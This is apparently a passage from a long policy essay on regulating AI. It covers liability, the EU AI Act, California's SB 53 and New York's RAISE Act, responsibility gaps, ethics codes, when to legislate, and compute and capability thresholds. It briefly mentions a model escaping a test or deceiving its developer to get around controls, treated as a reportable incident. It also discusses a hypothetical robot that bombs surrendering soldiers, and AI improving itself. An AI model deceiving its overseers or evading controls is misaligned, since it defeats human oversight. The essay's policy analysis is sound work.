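In their work on liability, however, Abraham and Sharkey expect any single rule for all AI to work badly. Regulating models rather than uses also has a drawback. The ability to find software flaws is as useful for repairing them as for exploiting them, and an official who looks only at the model can't tell which use will be more common. A law about "AI" in general could also cover spam filters.

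Rules for particular uses and rules for model developers can each be right for different risks. If the danger comes from the context, as when an employer relies on software that rejects older applicants, a rule for that use is easier to write and less likely to burden anyone else. If the danger comes with the model wherever it is used, it is more efficient for the developer to deal with it once. Harms too large for lawsuits to deter mostly call for rules on developers. Widely spread harms vary more, because a biased hiring tool and a flood of fake comments need quite different rules.

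### What developers of the leading models must now do

Three laws apply, or soon will, to the companies that develop the most capable models. The European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce the risks, test the models (including by trying to make them misbehave), protect them from theft, and report serious incidents. The postponement of the Act's rules on high-risk systems does not affect these duties.

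California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report when they release a new model. They must also send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is now similar to California's law but gives developers less time to report an incident.

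| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

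These laws mostly require a developer to examine its own risks and disclose them. None requires the developer to get a government's permission before releasing a model.

The size of the fines matters a lot when lawsuits don't deter. The $200 million precaution from the earlier example would cost the company a net $175 million, because it reduces expected liability by $25 million. If the company's turnover is $20 billion, the largest European fine is $600 million, so the company should comply if it thinks the chance of that fine is above about 30%. SB 53's $1 million fine is too small to have the same effect. A company that doesn't want to pay for a precaution is also unlikely to promise it in a framework it writes itself. SB 53 is therefore better at informing the state than at making a reluctant company spend money.

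The reporting duties may miss the most informative events. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that the European duty depends on how one reads a single definition. The Act defines a serious incident largely by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or a disrupted power grid. On a narrow reading, a model's escape from a test might not count if the model is caught before it does harm. LawAI proposes reading the duty in light of its purpose and giving companies more reason to report voluntarily. California's slightly broader definition includes a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, even when nobody has been hurt, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

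### What regulators don't know, and whom they listen to

Weil's main objection to rules of this kind is that agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies that build it, so some rules will be too strict, others too lax, and a few may make things worse. Regulators can make companies adopt safety practices that already work, but they can't easily make companies discover new ones. A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to keep looking for new practices.

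Shavell's 1983 model shows how much damage a regulator's ignorance does. Suppose one developer should spend $50 million a year on testing and another should spend $350 million, but the regulator can't tell which is which. If it requires $200 million from both, the first spends $150 million too much and the second $150 million too little. If lawsuits also worked reasonably well, the regulator could require only $100 million from each and rely on the threat of liability to make the riskier developer spend more. Shavell finds that this combination is generally better than either method alone. But if the threat of liability is weak enough, it adds nothing, and the regulator has to go back to requiring $200 million.

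For ordinary accidents, modest rules and liability can make up for each other's flaws. Lawsuits deter disasters least, so preventing a $1 trillion disaster has to depend mostly on rules. This is a problem for AI because disasters are also the risk regulators know least about.

Weil replies that a jury has the same problem, but later, after a system's failure has provided some evidence about it. Any attempt to reduce AI risk, including a regulation or a subsidy, relies on some estimate of how large the risk is. This is a good answer if small failures come first. Otherwise the jury gets its better information only after the disaster, and a poorly informed rule may be the only one that applies in time. Regulators can also learn more from companies through incident reports, independent tests and whistleblower protections. It makes sense to adopt those duties early, before anyone knows enough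 to write detailed technical standards.

Companies may also persuade regulators to serve their interests, which economists call capture. Large developers might welcome expensive rules that smaller rivals can't afford, or lobby to weaken rules they dislike. New York's legislature approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After technology companies lobbied against the bill, Governor Hochul agreed to sign it only with changes that cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. This doesn't prove capture, because bringing the law into line with California's was also a reasonable aim that benefits companies operating in both states.

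Van der Merwe and colleagues think courts are harder for industry to capture than regulators because there are many of them, spread across different states, although industries have also lobbied successfully to limit tort claims. They would therefore be cautious about letting a developer escape a lawsuit just because it followed the regulations. Under the usual American approach, breaking a safety rule is strong evidence of negligence, but obeying it isn't a complete defence. A developer that had persuaded a regulator to adopt a weak testing standard could still have to compensate someone its model injured, provided the damages were small enough for it to pay.

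## Whether existing ethics runs out as well

Ethics, as well as law, restrains AI companies. An engineer who thinks it would be wrong to release a model may refuse to do so, even if no regulator would block it. When people complain that ethics hasn't kept up with AI, they may mean that nobody knows what is right in a new situation, that nobody can fairly be held responsible when a machine does harm, or that people know what is right but nothing makes them do it. These complaints are easy to confuse, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

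Suppose a company runs a free chatbot that gives health advice. One evening a 58-year-old man tells it that his chest feels tight. It replies that he probably has indigestion, so he goes to bed and has a heart attack during the night. The company has also been selling users' messages to advertisers. Someone could make any of the three complaints about this case, but they aren't equally convincing.

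### Is there really no rule?

In his 1985 essay *What Is Computer Ethics?*, the philosopher James Moor argued that computers create "policy vacuums" because they let people do new things for which there is often no policy, or only one that seems inadequate. Filling a vacuum can be hard because people may also be confused about what they are dealing with. For example, before deciding how to protect computer programs, they had to decide whether a program is an expression of an idea, which copyright traditionally protects; a process, which patents protect; or an idea that nobody can own.

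Moor expected vacuums to keep appearing, because a computer can take over any activity that people can describe as inputs, outputs and logical steps, and doing so can change the activity itself. In the 1984 American presidential election, television networks used computers to project the winner while people in more than half the states were still voting. People who had mostly asked how well computers count votes now had to ask whether an election is fair when some voters already know the result.

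But Moor didn't think every wrong involving a computer reveals a vacuum. Stealing computers from an office is ordinary burglary. A programmer who diverts leftover fractions of a cent from bank interest into his own account is also an ordinary thief, although the bank may need a new policy to catch him.

Mussgnug (2025), in *Technology as uncharted territory*, argues that people who treat AI as new ethical ground overlook norms already in force. Mussgnug quotes the computer scientist Donald Gotterbarn, who joked that if using a computer makes something computer ethics, then robbing someone with a scalpel is a problem of medical ethics. Doctors, teachers and researchers have worked out their norms over a long time, sometimes after terrible abuses. The rules of medical research, for instance, owe a lot to revulsion at Nazi experiments and the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left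 black men with syphilis untreated. If a health chatbot is a new part of health care, medical confidentiality binds its developer from the start, and the developer has to justify any departure from it. Treating AI as a separate moral domain lets the developer regard confidentiality as an optional extra that nobody has yet "translated" to AI.

Some of Mussgnug's examples come from mental health. Apps that invite people to discuss their most personal troubles have shared the data widely, including for targeted marketing, which a therapist would not be allowed to do. Others come from research on poverty. Economists who measure poverty with surveys are supposed to validate their measures and explain their limits. Researchers who estimate it from satellite images and phone records commonly skip these steps. Studies have found that these estimates can miss short-term changes and understate extreme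 poverty. Aid may then go to the wrong villages, and residents can't challenge a figure that nobody can explain to them.

These examples show that developers have ignored good norms. They are weaker evidence that talk of "AI ethics" encouraged developers to ignore them, since a company that can sell its users' secrets has a motive to do so regardless of what philosophers write.

The man with the tight chest fits Mussgnug's argument well. Any doctor or nurse would have asked whether the pain spread to his arm and whether he was short of breath, and would have ruled out a heart attack before suggesting indigestion. They would also have kept his answers confidential. Iftikhar and colleagues (2025) applied professional standards in the same way in *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*. They asked licensed psychologists to review simulated counselling chats with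 language models. The psychologists could see what was wrong without a new ethics of AI, and the researchers identified 15 kinds of ethical risk, such as handling a crisis badly.

A chatbot's developer decides for everyone at once how cautious it should be. Health services already make similar decisions when they write scripts for nurse helplines or decide whom to screen for cancer, so the chatbot's scale does not in itself create an ethical vacuum. Suppose a million users a year ask about chest pain, and 10,000 of them are having a heart attack. A cautious setting sends 300,000 people to hospital and misses 100 heart attacks. A relaxed setting sends 100,000 and misses 500. The cautious setting therefore catches one more heart attack for every 500 extra hospital visits. Deciding whether that is worthwhile is hard, as it is for a helpline or a screening programme.

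A real vacuum is more likely when a general-purpose chatbot detects signs of illness that nobody asked about. Suppose a woman uses one for recipes and emails, and over six months her messages grow more confused. It isn't obvious whether the chatbot should mention this. A radiologist who spots a tumour while looking for a broken rib should report it, but that patient agreed to a medical examination. A friend would probably speak up, but a friend doesn't keep a searchable record of what she says. People first need to decide whether the chatbot is more like a clinician, a friend or a reference book, which is the kind of confusion Moor described.

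An obvious objection to Mussgnug is that old norms can be bad. In a 1961 survey, about 90% of American doctors said they generally preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. By 1979, 97% preferred to tell them. A chatbot that followed the medical norms of 1961 would have deceived its users. Mussgnug accepts that norms can be mistaken and asks only that people follow them until someone gives a good reason not to. That seems right for confidentiality, but less clearly right for the norm that only qualified people should give health advice, because under that norm someone who can't afford a doctor may get no advice at all.

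Mussgnug argues that professional norms apply to general-purpose models even if the models seem to belong to no profession. People move between work, church and their friends' homes, and must follow the norms of each place. A model that people use for medicine, teaching and law should therefore meet the norms of all three, or its developer should restrict it to uses whose norms it can meet. This is demanding, but it is reasonable to expect a company that wants customers in every profession to learn what those professions require.

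### Is there nobody to hold responsible?

Even if everyone agrees that the chatbot's advice was bad, there may be no person who deserves the blame. Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the principle that we can fairly hold someone responsible only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the user by providing instructions. If someone burns down his house with a candle that works normally, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is.

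Learning machines upset this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower learn from traffic patterns, and one leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since installation. It learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable, and nobody can tell what it has learned by inspecting its neural network. People cannot always supervise such machines either. Some work too fast, and others, such as software that diagnoses cancer in a remote village, are used because no expert is available. Matthias concludes that neither the maker nor the operator has enough control to deserve blame. He thinks giving up these machines is unrealistic, so society faces a responsibility gap.

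Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the argument to war. He imagines a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome. Its programmers couldn't predict what it would do after learning from experience, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for the acts of their grown-up children. The officer who sent it didn't choose the target, and punishing the robot is pointless unless it can suffer. Sparrow believes a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

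Critics of the argument attack different premises. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich rejects the premise that nobody has enough control. According to Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, he holds that an officer who can't control a particular harm still controls the risk of it, because she decides whether to deploy the weapon. Similarly, the health company can't tell which users will get bad advice, but it knows to expect about 500 missed heart attacks a year if it chooses the relaxed setting.

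Matthias considers statistics of this kind in a footnote and dismisses them because they don't guarantee that a machine will avoid errors. But responsibility doesn't usually require a guarantee. A drug company that knows one patient in 10,000 will have a dangerous reaction is responsible for deciding to sell the drug and for warning people of the risk, even though it can't predict which patients will fall ill. Matthias himself accepts that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for failing to warn buyers of the danger.

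Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers also supports Himmelreich. Sparrow points out that child soldiers act independently enough to escape their commander's control but aren't mature enough to be fully responsible. Yet we still conclude that someone has done wrong. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children and using them to fight. He was responsible for sending them into battle, whatever each child then did.

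Another questionable assumption is that one person must bear all the responsibility. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that Sparrow's problem can be solved by looking at the whole military chain of command. A company has a chain of command too. One executive may have set a release date that left no time for tests, while a staff doctor approved the relaxed setting. The danger of dividing responsibility is that each person's share becomes too small to matter. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a set of case studies of AI agents, warns that when agents trigger each other's actions, responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers in ways that are hard to sort out. A company therefore has good reason to write down who decides what before it releases anything.

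Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, reject the premise that responsibility requires control. They suggest that someone of high rank could sign a "blank check", agreeing in advance to answer for whatever the robots do. She would accept this burden in return for the prestige of her office, and her consent would distinguish her from a scapegoat. The idea resembles strict liability, and it works well if we want someone who must explain what happened, pay compensation or resign, but less well for assigning blame. Her signature doesn't mean she did anything wrong if she took every precaution, and it shouldn't protect a colleague who was careless.

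One could also argue that the machine itself can be held responsible. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests that the state and other people should be able to hold a dangerous AI agent accountable, or else its owner or another connected body. Switching off the agent or taking its money could protect people even if the agent feels nothing. But when a company owns the agent, Chesterman's worry about legal personhood applies, because the company could use the agent to avoid responsibility.

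Daniel Tigard denies that a case with nobody to blame leaves a gap. If no human is at fault and the machine isn't the kind of thing we can blame, he thinks the demand for a culprit was mistaken. Matthias describes such a case, in which a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost. That is acceptable for a rare accident, but it would be a poor way to treat the predictable failures of a product that millions of people use.

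Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, accepts that responsibility gaps exist but denies that they are always bad. Some choices are tragic because every option fails someone to whom we owe something. A doctor with two dying patients and time to save only one will let somebody down. She can tell herself that the choice isn't tragic, make it and live with the guilt, or delegate it. Delegating it to a machine might remove some of the burden instead of just moving it to a colleague.

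Danaher claims only that this is sometimes worthwhile. One difficulty is that people still have to choose the rule the machine follows, though they can at least do so calmly and in public, without two families waiting outside, which might be an improvement. Another is that a family may want a person to explain why their father didn't get the ventilator. In any case, the argument doesn't excuse the health company, because telling a man with chest pain to go to hospital isn't a tragic choice.

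Oimann and Tollon suggest a reason this debate has made so little progress. Some philosophers think responsibility depends on facts about a person, such as how much control she had, and that we should blame people only when those facts are present. Others think our practices of holding each other responsible are what make us responsible, so we can adapt those practices to new machines. None of the writers they examined who took the second view believed in a responsibility gap. They also complain that the debate has mostly been about weapons and self-driving cars in general, with little attention to what particular systems can do.

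The argument for a gap is strongest for blame, when careful people could neither foresee nor prevent the harm. Such cases are probably rarer than Matthias feared, since companies can test most chatbots before release and record what they do afterwards. But a European Commission report that Danaher cites distinguishes blame for a harm from the responsibility to explain it, the responsibility to pay for it, and the duty to prevent the next one. The health company can do the last three even if none of its staff deserves blame for the heart attack.

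### Do ethics codes change what people do?

Companies, governments and charities have written many AI principles. Mussgnug cites a 2023 review of 200 such documents, which mostly agreed on themes such as transparency, privacy and accountability. The review found that publication had peaked around 2018. If the main problem were a lack of rules, these documents should have solved much of it.

In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt explained why AI ethics principles might not be enough. Many of them imitated medical ethics, but AI development lacked several things that medicine has. Doctors share the aim of helping the patient and have a long tradition of working out what that requires. They also have tested ways of turning principles into practice, and they can lose their licence for betraying a patient. A software developer mainly answers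 to an employer, whose interests may conflict with those of users.

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 students and 105 professional developers a series of ethical problems. They told some participants to consider the code of the ACM, the main American computing society. The instruction made no observable difference to their decisions. However, the participants read the code once and answered hypothetical questions, so the experiment didn't test the effect of years of training or the threat of expulsion.

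More recent research suggests that many developers already recognise ethical problems but can't do much about them. For *It's about Power* (2023), Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 about their ethical concerns, which ranged from simple bugs to military uses of their work. Engineers often couldn't resolve these concerns because of their employers' incentives or their own fear of losing a job or visa. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali and colleagues interviewed people whose job was to put AI ethics into practice at technology companies. These employees struggled to get attention from colleagues whose priority was launching products, and raising a problem could put their own careers at risk. Both studies rely on people's own accounts, and those with a grievance may be more willing to talk, but the findings agree. Another set of principles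 would not have helped most of these employees.

Codes of conduct can work better when companies enforce them. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) combined more than 30 years of research on unethical choices at work. Merely having a code made no detectable difference, but employees made fewer unethical choices where the code was enforced. Companies that enforce their codes may also be better run in other ways, so enforcement may not explain the whole difference. A stronger test would follow similar AI companies before and after some of them gave an ethics board the power to stop a release.

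Therapy companies know that people expect their therapy to be private, but enforcement can help make them respect that expectation. In 2023 the American online counselling service BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after the Federal Trade Commission accused it of sharing users' health information with Facebook and other companies for advertising, despite promising to keep it private. The Commission relied on the general ban on deceptive practices, so it didn't have to invent a norm about therapy or find out who had written the software. The ban might not have applied if BetterHelp had made no such promise.

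### How morality and law change each other

So far, the norms have stayed the same while the technology changed, but technology can also change what people value. Hopster and Maas call a problem "first-order" if people can deal with it using their existing norms, and "second-order" if it makes them doubt those norms. The sale of therapy messages is a first-order problem. It would become second-order if people got so used to confiding in machines that they no longer expected privacy.

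In their model, technology, values and law each affect the other two. A technology can therefore affect the law by changing values, or affect values by changing the law. A lawyer who looks only at technology and law will miss the first route, and a philosopher who looks only at technology and values will miss the second.

In their example of generative AI, moral change comes before legal change. Copyright and patent law rely on ideas such as creativity and inventiveness. If anyone can produce a polished picture in seconds, people may come to admire such pictures less, or to value a work more because a human made it. They may then want copyright to protect human creativity in particular. AI may also reduce the credit people deserve for their work without reducing the blame. Someone who publishes a chatbot's essay still deserves blame if it is bad, but little praise if it is good. As more jobs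 consist of supervising AI, workers may find it harder to take credit for what they produce, which could lead to demands for changes in employment law.

Hopster and Maas argue that law helped to change what people mean by privacy. Digital technology had weakened the idea that privacy means secrecy, and people might have stopped caring about privacy altogether. Instead, they say, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, helped to establish the idea that information about people should flow only in appropriate ways. For example, a patient can tell her doctor about a miscarriage without accepting that an advertiser may hear of it. The account is plausible, but they offer it as a sketch and give no evidence of what people believed before and after 2016. The EU's 1995 directive had already restricted using data for new purposes, so the law may have been shaping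 this idea for much longer.

Seat belts are a clearer example of the law changing before behaviour did, and probably before attitudes did too. In the early 1980s, several years after the proposal Brownsword describes had failed, only about 14% of Americans wore them. New York then became the first state to require them. About nine in ten Americans wear seat belts now, and many would think it irresponsible to drive with a child who isn't wearing one. Safety campaigns also contributed, but a legislature that waited for nearly everyone to approve of seat belts might have waited a very long time.

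On this model, there is also a danger in waiting, because a company that breaks a norm often enough can help change people's values in a way that later excuses it. American courts, for example, decide whether the police need a warrant partly by asking whether society accepts a person's expectation of privacy as reasonable. If chatbot companies share intimate conversations for ten years and users resign themselves to it, a judge might conclude that nobody reasonably expects privacy in them. The legal protection could then shrink without any legislator voting to reduce it.

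### When a moral failure supports a new law

Better professional practice is usually the right response when practitioners share a norm, can recognise a breach and have some power over colleagues who commit one. A doctor who copies a chatbot's diagnosis without examining the patient violates standards other doctors already accept. Hospitals and medical boards can explain what proper checking involves and revise their advice as the software improves. A statute listing the questions a doctor must ask before relying on AI would soon be out of date and would leave her less room for judgement about the individual patient.

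A law is easier to justify when the people breaking the norm don't belong to the profession that upholds it. The health company has no medical licence to lose. If selling messages brings in $5 a year per user, a company with 2 million users gives up $10 million a year by keeping them confidential, and a less scrupulous rival can use the money it makes from selling messages to attract that company's customers. Users can't easily see which company keeps their secrets, so they can't reward it. In August 2025 Illinois passed such a law for mental health. It prohibits companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The law extended an old norm, that therapists should be qualified, to companies that no professional body could discipline. It may also deprive some people of the only help they can afford, which is a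 reason to check whether they find anything better.

When people don't know what is right, a detailed law is harder to defend. Legislators have no special insight into whether a chatbot should tell a woman that her emails sound confused. Companies could ask users in advance whether they want to hear such things, and doctors and patients' groups could study how people react. A law might still require companies to ask, because that protects users whichever answer turns out to be better. The law should do more if a mistake could cause serious, irreversible harm.

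A supposed responsibility gap is a reason for a law that names who must explain a failure, compensate the victims and fix the system, but not for punishing someone who had no real chance to prevent the harm. Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk AI, who would then have a licence to lose, as doctors do. But the engineers Widder studied often lacked the power to act on their concerns, and licensing them wouldn't stop an executive from overruling them. These duties, and the penalties for breaching them, should therefore fall mainly on the company that decides what to release.

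## Deciding when to legislate

A legislature that wants to impose new duties on AI companies still has to choose when. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why this is hard. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time people know, they depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s. The United States started phasing it out in the 1970s and didn't finish until 1996, partly because manufacturers had designed engines and refineries around it.

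The European Union's AI Act shows the risk of legislating early. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared nineteen months later, and legislators had to add a chapter on such models before adopting the Act in 2024. If they had adopted it before ChatGPT's release, the law would have lacked rules for what became a major class of AI products.

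### Waiting for courts, or acting first

In the 2026 article *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson argues that legislators should usually leave new technology to general laws that courts can adapt. One of his examples is the passenger lift, which terrified many of its first users. Courts dealt with injuries by asking whether the people who built and ran the lift had taken reasonable care. Legislatures then added detailed rules on the strength of ropes, the type of brakes and the qualifications of operators. In many states, nobody under 18 could operate a lift that travelled faster than 200 feet per minute, or just over two miles per hour. Minnesota required licensed operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

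Dickinson thinks such laws tend to protect established companies, which help shape the rules and can afford to comply with them. After Mississippi required social media platforms to verify users' ages, the small platform Bluesky stopped operating there. These laws are also hard to update. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in 1986 with sophisticated hackers in mind, and ten years later extended it to almost any computer connected to the internet. Once every office had computers, prosecutors could argue that an employee who broke company policy by checking her private email was committing a federal crime. The Supreme Court didn't reject that reading until 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*.

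These examples show that laws about one technology can be silly and can age badly, but not that people would have been better off without them. Some early lift statutes required safety clutches and automatic doors, which were surely good ideas. The CFAA doesn't help the case for general laws, because its trouble came from a vague phrase ("exceeds authorized access") rather than from too much detail. Courts can be slow too. They took decades to settle what that phrase meant, and railway workers waited 51 years for Congress to correct a rule that judges had made.

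The case for acting early is strongest when the harm is irreversible. The Rio Declaration's moderate version of the precautionary principle supports cost-effective early measures in such cases. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new technology has a serious flaw, and two years of use would reveal it. The flaw would cause $500 million of harm a year. A rule that prevents all of this harm costs $150 million a year. The following table gives the total expected cost of the harm and the rule over 20 years.

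| | A later rule would stop the harm | Nothing would stop the harm once it began |
|---|---|---|
| Wait two years, then decide | $370 million | $1 billion |
| Legislate now, and repeal the rule if there is no flaw | $570 million | $570 million |
| Legislate now, and never repeal the rule | $3 billion | $3 billion |

Waiting is best if a later rule would work. If it wouldn't, legislating now is best, but only if the legislature repeals the rule should it turn out to be unnecessary. Dickinson's historical argument is in effect that legislatures end up keeping such rules. Someone who accepts both his argument and the precautionary one should therefore want early rules for irreversible harms, and should work hard to make those rules easy to change.

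### Looking for gaps first

The most cautious way to time a new rule is to require a review of existing law first. In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI. In an interim report in August 2025, the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, recommended pausing the guardrails until the government had finished reviewing existing laws for gaps. It also recommended treating AI-specific rules as a last resort. The government's National AI Plan, published that December, relied on existing laws and set the guardrails aside. The government also promised almost A$30 million for an AI Safety Institute to test AI systems and advise regulators.

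This approach avoids banning the same thing twice, and it makes legislators say what they think existing law lacks. But officials who review statutes will notice gaps in the wording more easily than a lack of usable remedies. Anti-discrimination law, for example, looks complete on paper even though victims of biased hiring software often can't use it. A good review would therefore also cover complaints, insurance claims and incidents that never reached a court. It also needs a deadline, because if a rule is paused until the review is complete, the rule's opponents have a reason to prolong it. For irreversible harms, the government should have temporary protections in place during the review.

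### Counting operations

A legislature can also choose a numerical threshold in advance at which duties begin. For AI models, the threshold is usually based on the amount of computation used in training, measured in arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) it learns from. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁶ operations. A company can calculate this before it starts training, and a threshold that high would exempt almost all academic researchers.

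The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶. Both laws add up the stages of training, so a model trained with 7 × 10²⁵ operations in the first stage and 4 × 10²⁵ in fine-tuning passes California's threshold. The EU also counts computation used to generate synthetic training data.

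A second company that fine-tunes the finished model with another 10²⁵ operations would probably escape both laws' duties for the most advanced models. California's law covers only companies that have themselves used more than 10²⁶ operations on a model, or intend to. Under the European Commission's one-third guideline, the second company probably isn't a new provider, because it uses only about 9% of the operations used to train the original model.

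In December 2026 it became clear how much California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations misses. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer operations than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He wrote only "most", so the company's strongest models may have used more. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that his colleague Sam McCandlish said a rule based on 10²⁶ alone had also failed to cover the Hugging Face incident.

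The gap matters because SB 53's main duties, including the report on a new release, apply to frontier models. A developer with billions in revenue and one model above the threshold doesn't have to report on a second model below it, even if the second is more dangerous. Outsiders can't easily check whether a model is above the threshold, because companies usually keep the relevant figures secret.

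Lowering the number would help for a while. Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers since June, although McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about 15 months and less than 3 × 10²⁴ in two years. DeepSeek-V3, one of the strongest downloadable models when it appeared in December 2024, took only about 3 × 10²⁴.

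A low threshold also covers more models every year as computation gets cheaper. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. The research group Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to either handle a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. This growth is a reason to raise the threshold, even though efficiency is a reason to lower it. Kumar and Manning found that a relative threshold, covering models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, would cover a steadier number of models. It would still miss an efficient model that performed as well as the largest one with a fiftieth of the computation.

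Legislators could instead regulate companies above a certain size. SB 53 already does this in part, since its strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Ramakrishnan and the policy analyst Dean Ball have proposed regulating a company as a whole once it spends enough on AI research, perhaps $1 billion a year. This would cover efficient models, models the company uses only internally, and careless security around both. It would miss a small company with a dangerous model. A capability test, which examines what a model can do, would catch that company if somebody ran it.

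The four models below are invented. The start-up's model has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, a tenth of them written by a much larger model. Training took only about 8 × 10²⁴ operations, even including those the larger model used to write its tokens.

| Model | Over 10²⁶? | Over 10²⁵? | Large company? | Passes a hacking test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company's biggest model (2 × 10²⁶) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
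| Large company's efficient model (6 × 10²⁵) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Start-up's small model (8 × 10²⁴) | No | No | No | Yes |
| Large company's translation model (3 × 10²⁵) | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The European rule deals with some of these problems because crossing its threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. The maker of the translation model can argue that the model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold after considering the model's abilities, number of users and other evidence. But an official has to notice the start-up before the Commission can designate its model.

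Better measures than raw computation may be possible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. An efficient model reaches a low loss with less computation, so a limit based on loss would still apply to it. But Kaplan points out that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model, for example, to solve science problems and write code, so a limit based on loss alone could miss a model that learned to hack at that stage.

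The low Claude figures also weaken the case for controlling AI by monitoring large computing clusters. In the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) calls them bad news for most proposed international agreements, which rely on verifying who has enough computing power. If dangerous models need less computation every year, inspectors have to watch smaller and smaller clusters. Monitoring may still gain time, because the first company to reach a new ability will usually need more computation than those that copy it.

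### When a named ability appears

A rule can take effect when a model first shows a particular ability. This ties the rule to the danger itself, and legislators can agree on it before they agree on when the danger will arrive. Several leading AI companies have voluntarily made such "if-then" commitments. For example, a company might promise that if a model could talk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the company would make sure customers couldn't easily get that help. Skladany's *Adaptive AI Laws* calls these commitments promising but insufficient, because they don't bind every company, carry no penalties, and let each company decide privately what is safe enough.

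The hardest part of writing such a rule is describing the ability. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It has not become law. Covering precursors makes sense because a ban that applied only once superintelligence existed might come too late to enforce. But the libertarian magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI.

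This could happen with any list of traits. Suppose a law named "the ability to write software that improves an AI model". That ability is a plausible step towards superintelligence, but ordinary coding assistants also have it. If the drafters added "without human involvement", a company could avoid the law by employing someone to click "approve".

The objection is a strong argument against a ban but a weak one against a duty to test. A trait that is described more broadly should carry milder legal consequences. Nobody should go to prison for selling a coding assistant, but it may be reasonable to ask its maker to test whether it can also improve itself.

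Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. The ban would still need to define where prohibited self-improvement begins, because Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems as already automating more of the work of building themselves. Anthropic proposes to measure how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

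With measures like these, a law could require outside inspection when AI does half of a company's research and a pause when it does nearly all of it. Someone would still have to decide how to measure AI's share. If AI writes 90% of the code but people choose every experiment, its share could be counted as 90% or much less. A company that wanted to avoid a pause would choose the lower figure, so an outside body should set the method.

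Ability tests also come late. A company knows before training begins how much computation it will use, but it can test a model only once the model exists. Models can also go suddenly from failure to success, as happened between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests. A law that required better security only after the first success would leave a company with a dangerous model and no time to prepare. A better law would set the trigger well below the feared ability, such as at getting halfway through the network.

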